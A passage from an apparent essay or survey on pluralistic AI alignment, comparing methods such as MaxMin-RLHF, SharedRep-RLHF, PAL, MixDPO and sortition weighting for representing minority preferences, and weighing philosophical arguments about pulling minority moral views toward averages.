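|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
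| One rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information. The last result is weak evidence for this, because requiring agreement discards about 85 percent of the answers. The gap between averaging and majority voting is more convincing, since both supply one label per answer. If one rater in three finds an answer very toxic, the average changes but the majority vote doesn't. However, the experiment measures toxicity, and all five methods produce a model with a single set of preferences, so the results don't show that keeping all the ratings preserves minority views.

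### A separate model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts raters into groups, either by known traits or by the pattern of their choices. It fits a separate reward model to each group's data, so it doesn't pool preferences across groups when estimating them. It then trains the AI system to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

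Suppose the majority, 90 percent of raters, scores one answer 0.9 and another 0.6, while the minority scores them 0.2 and 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.60. MaxMin picks the second, however small the minority is, because it compares each answer's lowest group score, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

MaxMin requires scores that are comparable across groups, and choices alone don't supply them. Adding 0.5 to all of the minority's scores would leave every prediction about its choices unchanged, but MaxMin would now pick the first answer. Additional assumptions can make the scores comparable, but the outcome then depends on those assumptions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) instead minimises the largest regret, meaning the reward that a group loses compared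 with a system trained for that group alone. Regret is a difference between two scores from the same group, so an added constant cancels out.

A small group also has little data for its own reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested this on film reviews, with a simulated majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred short ones. MaxMin served the minority worse as its share of the data fell, and the two groups did roughly equally well only once that share reached about 20 percent. MaxMin gives the minority full weight in the decision, but that helps little if the estimate of the minority's preferences is wrong.

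### Borrowing through shared features

Mukherjee and colleagues designed SharedRep-RLHF to improve that estimate. The method works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers.
2. A layer that all groups share condenses the list into K features, which might correspond to qualities such as brevity or correctness.
3. Each group has its own K weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The group's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the features.
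4. The method fits the shared layer and all the weights together, using everybody's choices.
5. It lowers the estimated rewards where the data leave them uncertain.
6. It trains the AI system to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as MaxMin does.

This approach uses everybody's data to learn what people might care about, and each group's own choices to estimate how much that group cares about each thing. That differs from moving the minority's estimate toward the majority's. PEBS does nearly the reverse, since it keeps one ranking of answers for everybody but lets raters differ in how they use the rating scale.

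Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a bound on the error shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, even if the added comparisons come from outside the group. For a minority with 5 percent of the data, this would make the bound about 4.5 times as tight. That seems too optimistic for the group's weights, because nobody else's choices show how much the minority values brevity. The gain is more plausible for the shared features.

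The experiments compare the two methods on film reviews and on answers to school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the minority's reward was higher than under a MaxMin system trained on the true preferences.

| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
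| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | | | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

SharedRep did better than MaxMin for the minority in every comparison on reviews, and on mathematics when the minority supplied 10 percent of the data or less. The largest gain, about 20 percentage points, came when the minority supplied 5 percent. MaxMin did unusually badly at that share, worse than at 1 percent, so part of the gain may be due to chance or unstable training. On mathematics, SharedRep's results got worse as the minority supplied more data, and MaxMin was ahead at 15 and 20 percent.

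Borrowing from other groups' data should become less useful as a group supplies more of its own. Suppose a modeller can estimate a minority's average approval from its own members, who answer once each, or use the majority's average instead. With ten members, the minority's own average has a standard error of about 11 points, so the majority's average is the better estimate if the two groups' true averages differ by less than that. With 100 members, the majority's average is better only if the difference is below 4 points. Unlike partial pooling, SharedRep has no explicit weight on a group's own data that rises with the size of the group.

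### Whether the shared structure is real

SharedRep can help a minority if the features that explain the majority's choices also explain some of the minority's. The researchers designed these experiments to meet that condition. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the longer version of the paper, explains that the majority in the review test wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70 percent positivity and 30 percent brevity. It describes brevity as a shared preference that the method is designed to exploit. In the mathematics test, correctness made up 20 percent of each group's score. The rest of the majority's score was for brevity, and the rest of the minority's was for teaching by asking questions, which tends to make answers longer. The weaker results on mathematics fit the idea that borrowing helps less when groups have less in common, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish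 it.

It is also hard to credit the shared features with the borrowing, because the formula didn't force the groups to share anything. Both tests had two groups, and K, the number of features, was 2 for reviews and 16 for mathematics. With at least as many features as groups, each group can have its own feature, which amounts to fitting separate models. The borrowing presumably came from training one network on both groups' data, much as brief training from a common starting point causes shrinkage.

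A better test would use real groups and hide some of each minority's choices. Researchers would then predict those choices with a separate model for each group, a common model for all groups, and a model that shares information between groups. They would report separate results for questions on which the minority and majority disagree. If sharing improved predictions only where the groups agreed, it would be making the minority look more like everyone else. The test should also include a minority whose concerns are absent from the majority's data. For example, a model trained on secular raters' preferences for kindness and clarity may have no feature for whether an answer respects a religious duty.

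Some datasets can't support such a test because they contain too little information about each person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in known features, a dataset with only one choice between two answers from each person can't reveal hidden types of preference, however many people take part. If half of all users choose a formal answer and half a casual one, the population may consist of two camps with firm tastes, or everybody may be indifferent.

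A choice among three answers, two formal and one casual, can show whether people are indifferent to formality or split into two equal camps. Indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time. With two camps, half would choose the casual answer and the other half would divide between the formal ones. Asking each person for several choices would also help, since members of a camp would choose consistently.

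### Prototypes and a common distribution

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses data from many people, but it estimates preferences for individuals. It learns a small number of prototypes, each a typical set of preferences, from everybody's data. It then describes each user as a mixture of prototypes, with weights learned from that user's own choices. For a new user, the model can start from the average of earlier users, which is complete pooling until the new user makes some choices.

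Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts. With ten choices from each new user, it predicted 91.6 percent of their other choices correctly. A single model for all users was right 55.4 percent of the time, and an earlier personalised method was no more accurate for new users. But these preferences were artificial too. The majority always favoured longer summaries and the minority shorter ones, so two prototypes described the population perfectly. On a dataset of real choices between pictures, PAL beat the previous best model by about 2 percent when both were trained on the same data.

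Prototypes limit how unusual a person can appear. If the only prototypes on an approval scale are at 20 and 80, someone whose true approval is 5 can't get an estimate below 20, however often they answer. The estimate would eventually reach 5 with ordinary partial pooling. A developer can add prototypes, but the model will learn one for a rare view only if enough people in the data hold it.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let people differ in how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Standard DPO gives every choice the same sensitivity to the difference in quality between two answers. MixDPO draws the sensitivity from a distribution, whose shape it learns from the whole dataset:

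P(choosing the first answer) = average over β of 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in reward))

On PRISM, this raised the share of a small model's answers that an AI judge preferred to a baseline from 51.1 to 62.3 percent, and another small model's share from 65.0 to 67.9 percent. With the first model, MixDPO also fitted the choices of PRISM's demographic groups better on average. On a more uniform dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, results depended on the assumed distribution. One version gained about 2 points on each model, while another lost 11 points on one model and 17 on the other.

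Sensitivity (β) in MixDPO is always positive, so the model completely pools the direction of preference, a limit that Imai and colleagues acknowledge. If the shared reward is much higher for one answer and somebody picks the other, that choice is most probable when their β is close to zero. The model therefore represents a firm conviction against the majority as a lack of interest. MixDPO suits people who agree about what makes an answer good but care about it to different degrees, which doesn't describe many moral disagreements.

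### Whose data count and how groups share influence

A developer can also keep the estimation method and change the people it learns from. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use sortition, the lottery with quotas that selects members of citizens' assemblies. From PRISM's 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Their Hard Panel method trains only on the panel's choices. Their Soft Panel method keeps everyone's data but weights each rater by their probability of being selected in the lottery, so its objective equals the Hard Panel objective averaged over many lotteries.

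An AI judge compared the trained models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. It preferred the Hard Panel model to a baseline trained on all of PRISM in 61.8 percent of comparisons. It preferred the Soft Panel model to the same baseline in only 52.0 percent.

These results don't clearly show that representing Americans caused the improvement. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, yet the panel beat PRISM's own representative American sample 57.6 percent of the time. Sana and colleagues also drew only one panel, so some of its advantage may be luck. The model trained on all of PRISM differs from the panel models in how it weights raters as well as in whom it represents. It counts every comparison equally, so people who supplied more have more influence, whereas neither panel method gives raters extra weight for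 supplying more. If the lottery were responsible for the improvement, Soft Panel should have done nearly as well as Hard Panel. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later account of the work, adds a second dataset and concludes that the benefit depends on the data, with Soft Panel becoming more competitive when selecting a panel would discard much higher-quality data.

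Sortition, like the survey weights discussed earlier, changes the centre but keeps complete pooling. A minority that makes up 5 percent of the population gets 5 percent of the influence on one shared set of preferences, so it still loses almost every time everybody else disagrees with it about an answer.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues instead change how groups share influence over the system's answers, aiming for it to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons between pairs of answers don't fully reveal how many people rank each answer first. Suppose 60 percent of one population rank three answers in the order XYZ, and 40 percent rank them ZYX. A second population divides 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent among the rankings XYZ, XZY, YZX and ZYX. In both, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z by 60 to 40, yet Y is the first choice of 20 percent of the second population and of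 nobody in the first.

The method therefore uses an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first, which is the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. In the example, the limits are 60 percent for X and 40 percent each for Y and Z. Dividing each by their sum gives X 43 percent of the system's answers and the other two 29 percent each. Every group gets at least 71 percent of its proportional share, but in the first population Y gets 29 percent although it is nobody's favourite.

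Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested the proportional method on film rankings from 1,297 people. People preferred ordinary RLHF's choices to a random film 77.8 percent of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. People preferred the proportional method's choices to a random film 59.9 percent of the time, and it gave every group of fans at least about half its share. The researchers also prove that no method can both guarantee proportional shares and always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote.

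Giving answers in proportion to their popularity doesn't necessarily match them to the people who want them. If 95 percent of users prefer one answer and 5 percent another, a proportional system gives a member of the minority the preferred answer only 5 percent of the time. Across all users, it gives the preferred answer 90.5 percent of the time, while a system that always follows the majority does so 95 percent of the time. Proportionality makes more sense when the answers should represent a public, as in a simulated survey. For personal advice, a minority would benefit more from steering based on accurate estimates of what its members want.

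### Whether trained models vary less than people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ali and colleagues) compared 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found significantly less variation in preferences among the models than among the people. Users therefore can't count on finding views that one chatbot lacks by switching to another.

This similarity also affects the data that developers collect, because raters usually choose between answers that language models have written. If every answer to a question about divorce gives secular advice, a religious rater can only choose the best-written one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes existing practices as unable to learn certain preferences. A better pooling method can't recover a preference that the rater had no way to express. The paper proposes sampling more varied answers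 before asking people to choose.

Alignment training itself may cause part of the loss. Sorensen and colleagues cite their own experiments and other research as evidence that standard alignment methods might make models less distributionally pluralistic. A low β could be one cause, since it can turn a 60–40 split into 98–2.

Models that give similar answers may still contain information about cultural differences. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly language models represent different countries internally, then compared this with how similar those countries' answers are in the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations were 0.28, 0.34 and 0.52 for three models. Geographic distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey differences, only slightly lower than the weakest model's. The test covers only differences between countries.

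A developer could try to use this information by asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country would. Even a model that always gave the country's exact average answer would miss most of the variation in people's views. With the earlier variances of 144 between countries and 400 within them, it would reproduce 26 percent of the total variance and none of the disagreement within any country. It would still get a perfect score on a test that compared only averages, so Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) makes this comparison for country prompts, using 101 survey questions, 13 countries and four recent models. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues thought the problem of steering models to particular perspectives was far from solved.

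Training on different groups' ratings produces different models. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of data from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. But one AI judge scored all the models by a single standard, so the scores don't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings. Each model also gave one fixed answer to each prompt, although the raters within every group disagreed widely.

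Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether training can restore variation. They trained a small language model on choices from pairs of simulated groups that wanted different kinds of answers. For each training method, they estimated the ratio of each group's share of the model's answers to its share of the population, and took the lowest. A score of 1 means that every group's share of the answers matches its share of the population.

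| What the groups disagreed about | Proportional method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Level of expertise | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Amount of information | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Style | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The proportional method had clearly helped with film rankings, but it made almost no difference to two of these disagreements and did slightly worse than DPO on the third. When the groups disagreed about how much information to include, both methods gave one group only about a seventh of its share.

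## Whether minority moral views should be pulled toward the average

When a group has supplied little data, a developer can use its few answers as given or pull them toward a wider average. The arguments for pulling them are that it could improve accuracy, reduce the risk of manipulation and help protect basic rights.

### Three arguments for pulling

The argument from accuracy is the most common:

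1. An AI system that misjudges what people value can harm them.
2. When a group has supplied little data, pulling its estimate toward a wider average reduces the expected error.
3. A developer should choose the method that does the least harm.
4. Therefore, the developer should pull the estimate for such a group toward the wider average.

The second premise is true on average over many groups, but not for a group far from the centre. Less error also doesn't always mean less harm. Suppose an AI system plans a conference dinner and has to guess who eats pork. If 95 of the 100 guests do, assuming that everyone does produces five mistakes, and assuming that nobody does produces 95. The first assumption still does more harm, because the 95 lose little by eating chicken, whereas an observant Muslim or Jew who unknowingly eats pork has broken a religious law. The argument also leaves open which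 wider average to use.

Small samples are also easy to manipulate:

1. If a group has few respondents, a handful of people acting together can determine its average.
2. Pulling the group toward a wider average limits how far they can move the estimate.
3. Developers should limit manipulation where they can.
4. Therefore, they should pull estimates for groups with few respondents.

The second premise is the problem. Partial pooling can't distinguish a coordinated group from a sincere one, so it discounts honest answers as much as dishonest ones. It also gives a group's average more weight as the group supplies more answers, so manipulators can weaken the limit by recruiting more people to answer.

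The argument from rights concerns what some groups believe:

1. Some local majorities approve of violating other people's basic rights.
2. An AI system should not help anyone to violate those rights.
3. On such questions, the world average is more protective than the local one.
4. Therefore, a model should pull local views toward the world average.

Few people would reject the first two premises. The third is often false. Even when it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an average is a poor substitute for a limit.

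### Rights limits and averages

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they approve of a daughter refusing a marriage her parents arranged. The world average is 70, and one region's respondents average 30. Using the earlier variances of 144 between countries, 400 within them and 900 for the noise in an answer, a model puts the region at 49 from ten respondents and at 30 from 1,000. Daughters could not rely on this pull for protection, because it nearly disappears when researchers interview more people, and a right is supposed to hold however many people oppose it and however well a survey measures their opposition.

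The pull toward the average also affects questions on which nobody's rights are at stake, such as how to hold a funeral. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill accepts restraints that protect the rights of others, but not restraints that rest only on other people's displeasure. A pull toward the world average can't reflect this distinction, because it depends only on how far a practice is from the average, whether the practice is an unusual funeral or a forced marriage.

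The average may violate rights too. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, argues that virtually no culture, majority or minority, would pass a test of sex equality that covered family life. Families nearly everywhere expect women to do most of the unpaid work, for example. Okin adds that a minority is sometimes less patriarchal than the majority around it. Pulling such a minority toward the average would make its views look less favourable to women than they are. *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, a law review article, questions Okin's premise that Western liberal societies subordinate women less than immigrant minorities do. If that objection is right, the majority is an even less suitable standard.

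A developer can instead leave the estimate at 30 and set a fixed rule that the system never helps anyone force a marriage. The programme that governments agreed at the 1995 women's conference in Beijing, which Okin quotes, likewise makes protecting human rights a duty of states "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems".

Someone has to choose the limits, and even liberals disagree about what a liberal society may demand of minority communities. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes several views. Michael Oakeshott and John Gray ask only for basic civility, which rules out murder and inciting hatred. Chandran Kukathas also asks communities to let dissenters leave. Will Kymlicka asks them to respect basic liberties and practise equality between the sexes. Deferring to the world average doesn't avoid this dispute, because it is one more position in it, and it would have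 permitted slavery wherever most people accepted it.

### The case against pulling

Random errors and errors toward the majority can be equally large and still differ morally. As the example of regions A and B showed, errors toward the majority don't cancel out across a group, so they weaken the group's voice. They also accumulate for each member, because every system that uses the same centre will misjudge that person in the same way.

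Refusing to pool can also harm minorities. The plain average of twelve people who answer once each has a standard error of about 10 points, so about one such group in twenty will appear more than 20 points from its true position. Some minorities would look far more extreme than they are, which could feed prejudice against them. A modeller who does pool can also publish the estimate, the centre and the weight, so that anyone can work out the group's own average. This addresses the complaint about hidden bias, but it doesn't help if an AI system acts on the pooled estimate.

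Another objection is that communities have a claim to speak for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) describes the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that people can suffer real damage when the society around them reflects back a demeaning picture of them. It also describes three principles Caitlin Tom drew from studying how national museums represent indigenous peoples: institutions should respect how a group defines itself, respond to its requests for recognition on its own terms, and leave room for its members to disagree about what the group stands for.

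The claim is strong when a community has stated its position. Twelve survey respondents haven't done that, and they may not know that anyone will treat their answers as their community's view. Tom's third principle also counts against treating any single figure, pooled or not, as the group's view.

Dissent can also benefit people who don't share it, because they can discover a better way of living only if someone tries it first. Mill calls custom "presumptive evidence" of what experience has taught people, which gives it some claim to deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. Mill thought that a "plurality of paths" explained Europe's progress, yet he dismissed the whole East as ruled by custom. His dismissal is a warning about judging other cultures from outside, since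 a society can look uniform to people who know little about its disagreements.

A defender of pooling can accept nearly all of this, because predicting that someone probably holds a common view doesn't stop them from holding an unusual one. The objection is stronger if the prediction affects what people later say or think.

### Whether averages feed on themselves

Mill warned that the demand for others to resemble us "grows by what it feeds on", and that people who no longer see diversity soon become unable to conceive of it. A value model could have a similar effect if, as in the earlier example, an AI system used its estimates to decide which moral arguments to show people. Suppose the model estimates each person's view from one answer, and each person then moves a tenth of the way from their own view toward the estimate. Because the estimates lie closer to the average than the views do,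 the variance between people falls from 400 to 347. A modeller who measures the variance again will lower the own-data weight from 0.31 to 0.28, which moves the next estimates even closer to the average. After five rounds, the variance is 186 and the weight is 0.17. The average stays the same, so someone who monitors only the average won't detect the change.

With 36 answers from each person in every round, the variance would fall only to about 378, because the estimates would be close to people's real views. The effect also depends on whether people move toward what a system shows them and whether their changed answers go back into the model.

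In one experiment, AI suggestions changed what people wrote. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to request leave from work. The language model GPT-4o offered autocomplete suggestions to 65 of them, commonly including pizza and Christmas. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. Indians moved toward Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved toward Indians', although both effects were small. Participants saw the suggestions while they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

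AI can also narrow the range of survey answers that researchers collect. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that 34 percent of participants from a popular online platform said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-written answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. The AI answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. Among the humans, 29.6 percent wanted their data deleted, compared with 11.1 percent of the AI answers. A model trained on a mixture of the two would underestimate both the variety of human views and the demand for deletion.

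Evidence for the complete loop is weaker. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes such a loop, in which models favour common patterns and users adopt them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied it mathematically, in simulations and in records of real use. In their mathematical model, an AI system and its users all try to estimate one unknown quantity. Each user treats the system's view as independent evidence, although it already includes the user's own, and so counts the same evidence twice. The group settles on a false answer if

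number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving the other's view as much credence as one's own. With 100 users, both kinds of trust need only be slightly above 0.1. By the same formula, the group still reaches the truth if the AI counts all 100 users as one independent source and nobody trusts the AI more than themselves. The danger therefore comes from treating repeated opinions as new evidence, an error that a developer can partly correct. The model also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is disputed for moral questions.

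Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model. In each round, an apparent expert summarised everyone's beliefs about a controversial topic, and the simulated people updated theirs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. For value models, this suggests that feedback can reduce the variety of views without moving people toward the original average. But language models told to trust an authority may behave quite differently from people.

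The real records cover about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. On morality, politics and religion, the main measure of variety in users' messages turned downward after each of the three model updates the researchers could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. The messages also record what people asked about, which can change while their moral views stay the same.

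None of these studies tests a value model that shrinks its estimates toward the average, but they give developers a reason to monitor the variance of people's views and to keep answers that an AI system may have influenced separate from other answers. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) identifies two design choices: whether users share one AI system or each have a personalised one, and whether their writing affects the system's later behaviour. Personalisation can preserve differences between people, but Qiu and colleagues point out that it may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

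### A people with twelve respondents

Suppose twelve members of a small people each answer one question, and their answers average 20, while the world average is 50. As with the small-scale societies discussed earlier, the estimate for the whole people depends on the variance between peoples. That variance could be 144, or 576 if small peoples typically differ from the world average by twice as much as nations do. We can't tell from twelve answers which is right, but the table shows how much additional interviews would help.

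| Variance between peoples | Estimate with 12 respondents | Estimate with 112 respondents, same average |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 33 | 22 |
| 576 | 25 | 21 |

The argument from accuracy justifies some pull toward the average. The argument about the direction of errors supports using the larger variance or capping how far the estimate moves. With twelve respondents, the choice of variance changes the estimate by 8 points. A hundred more interviews would reduce this difference to less than 2 points, so doing them is much more useful than finding a better argument about the variance.

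The twelve must also be reasonably typical of their people. If all of them are young men from the capital, neither their average nor the pooled estimate represents everyone else, and interviewing a hundred more young men from the capital wouldn't fix this. Where further interviews are impossible, the modeller can use an average of similar peoples as the centre. Following Tom's principle of self-definition, the modeller could ask members which peoples they consider similar, but should check their answer against any available data.

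### An early abolitionist

In a hypothetical survey of free citizens in a slaveholding society, approval of slavery averages 85, and an abolitionist answers 5. A model that pulls estimates toward the citizens' average puts the abolitionist's approval at 60 after one answer and 10 after thirty-six. As with the pacifist, more answers would correct the estimate, but a system that acts after one answer would treat a committed opponent of slavery as a mild supporter.

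Much of the distance between the abolitionist and the average comes from the choice of respondents. If enslaved people made up 40 percent of the population and their approval of slavery averaged 5, including them would lower the average from 85 to 53. Mill remarks that the "public" in America whose opinion counted as public opinion was the whole white population. Partial pooling can't correct this, because enslaved people who never answered have no influence on the average.

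Defenders of pooling can reply that most lone dissenters, unlike the abolitionists, don't improve on the majority view. Mill also thought that few people's experiments in living would improve on established practice if others adopted them. In a survey today, someone who approves of slavery would be the outlier, and the same formula would pull that answer toward disapproval, because it adjusts outlying answers whether or not they are right.

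That is a good reason not to adopt an outlier's view automatically, but it doesn't justify misreporting it. A model can record the abolitionist's answer as 5 without recommending anything. But if the developer keeps only the pooled estimate of 60, later readers can't learn that anyone firmly objected. The argument from rights doesn't support pooling here either, because the society's average view threatened rights and the abolitionist was defending them.

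### A coordinated group of insincere raters

Suppose a region has twelve sincere respondents who average 30, while the world average is 50. Partial pooling puts the region at 39. Eight people who have agreed to answer 100 then join the survey. They raise the region's plain average from 30 to 58 and its pooled estimate from 39 to 56. Pooling reduces the shift from 28 points to 17, but the eight still move the estimate from disapproval to mild approval. If 40 such people join, the pooled estimate reaches 79.

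The formula fails because it treats the eight respondents as independent. If the modeller discovered the coordination and counted them as one respondent, the estimate would be 41. Removing them would give 39 again. Either correction works much better than pooling alone, but both require evidence of coordination.

Similar wording is one possible sign that AI wrote survey answers. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found that falsified answers were polished but followed shared templates, such as a struggle and then an uplifting lesson. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that real respondents gave similar answers to similar questions, while AI answers written for an invented person depended much less on the question.

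These checks can also flag sincere people. Members of a small religious community may use the same phrases because they learned them from the same teacher. Someone answering in a second language may use AI to express a sincere opinion. If a third of participants use AI for help, rejecting all their answers would discard many honest ones. A check on wording would also miss manipulators who write their own answers or only click on ratings.

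Combining such signs with evidence about recruitment is safer. The modeller can compare randomly selected people with volunteers who arrived together, and can recontact some of them. If only the volunteers answer 100, the modeller has a reason to doubt them other than their disagreement with the rest of the world. Treating disagreement itself as suspicious would repeat the mistake of assuming that dissenters are wrong.

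### A region that denies rights to some of its members

Suppose that in the region where approval of a daughter's right to refuse a marriage averages 30, young women make up a fifth of the population and average 62, while everyone else averages 22. Philosophers call such a group a "minority within a minority". The table shows how different kinds of pooling would affect the estimate for a young woman who has given a single answer of 62.

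| Model | Region's average | The young woman |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 30 | 62 |
| Members pulled toward the region only | 30 | 40 |
| Region also pulled toward the world, ten respondents | 49 | 53 |
| Region also pulled toward the world, 1,000 respondents | 30 | 40 |
| Members pulled toward the average for young women there | 30 | 62 |

Pulling members toward the regional average turns her approval of the right to refuse into mild disapproval. Pulling the region toward the world average partly reverses this, but only because her view is closer to the world average than her neighbours' views are, and only while the region has few respondents. Both pulls would misrepresent another dissenter who opposed the right even more firmly than the region does.

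The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kymlicka's distinction between two kinds of group rights, which closely matches these two pulls. *External protections* shield a minority from the power of the wider society, while *internal restrictions* limit the freedom of its own members. Kymlicka defends external protections and rejects internal restrictions. By analogy, a developer could refuse to pull the region toward the world average and also refuse to treat the regional average as each member's view. Although the regional average is an estimate and not a law, it can work like an internal restriction if an AI system uses it to decide which options to mention to a daughter.

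Many feminist critics reply that protecting a group from outside pressure can strengthen the people who restrict its members. If a developer rejects the world average out of respect for the region but then applies the regional average to everyone in it, the system will likewise repeat the majority's view to the daughters who oppose it. Leaders may also exaggerate how united their group is. If researchers recruited only people the elders recommended, they might estimate the variance within the region at 100 instead of 400. The estimate for the young woman would then fall from 40 to 33.

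Okin gives reasons to doubt survey answers even when nobody has pulled them toward the average. Young women may accept a custom because they lack power or have learned from childhood to value themselves less, and families can punish those who object. A young woman who answers 30 might then be answering out of fear. Okin therefore wants young women to be fully represented when groups negotiate for special rights, and warns that older women often help enforce the rules. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replies that separating younger from older women resembles "divide and rule", and that liberal values are not foreign to many post-colonial peoples. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, objects to treating women's issues as the only problem for cultural rights. Researchers who looked only for disagreement between the sexes could miss religious dissenters and sexual minorities.

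Scholars also disagree about how much outsiders should intervene. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism conflicts with multiculturalism when multiculturalism means tolerating communities that may not respect women's interests. The philosopher Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that a state which has oppressed a group can't simply force that group to end its own discrimination, though he makes an exception for serious physical harm. His argument is a serious objection to presenting the world average as a programme of reform, but a much weaker one to recording what the young women say, since they belong to the oppressed group too.

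Reporting 62 for young women and 22 for everybody else is more informative than reporting 30 for the region, but it still doesn't show what any one woman thinks. If estimates are pulled toward the average for young women, a young woman who supports the custom and answers 20 once would get an estimate of 56. She would then be stereotyped by her age and sex instead of her region. A fixed limit can protect women who oppose the custom and women who support it without guessing their views, if the system refuses to help anyone force a marriage but helps a woman who chooses an arranged one.

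### Finding out instead of guessing

The most direct remedy is to collect more data where it is scarce. Researchers can recruit extra respondents from small groups and weight the results so the larger sample doesn't distort the national average. In the region above, they would need to recruit young women separately and interview them in private. But more interviews cost money, and repeated requests can burden a small group. Some people can't answer safely, and a community may refuse to take part.

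An AI system can ask the person it is talking to. A second answer of 62 would raise the estimate for the young woman only from 40 to 45, because each answer is noisy. It is usually better to ask what she wants help with, or to let her correct the system's assumption. The system should ask before it shows an estimate, since people may drift toward the number they see. Asking has limits when relatives share the device, and people don't want to answer a questionnaire before every piece of advice.

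If neither is possible, the developer can keep the uncertainty. The young woman's estimate of 40 has a standard deviation of about 17 points, which leaves a 27 percent chance that her true approval is above 50. Reporting that chance is more honest than calling her a mild opponent of the right to refuse. But the range of uncertainty still depends on the regional centre, so it can be too narrow or in the wrong place. The system may also have to act despite the uncertainty.

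How much evidence a system needs before acting can depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly assuming she accepts her parents' choice is nine times as bad as wrongly assuming she doesn't. The system should then assume acceptance only if its probability exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. The model's estimate is 73 percent, which is too low. If the system were only choosing a film for her and both mistakes were equally bad, 73 percent would be enough, because the threshold would be 50 percent. The developer can therefore require a higher probability when a mistake would be grave, without changing the estimate of what she thinks.

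Someone must still decide that one mistake is nine times as bad as another. A caterer who has never kept a religious food law may think that serving pork by accident hardly matters. Developers should ask the people a mistake would affect how bad it would be. Even a group too small to give a precise average can often say which mistakes would be serious.
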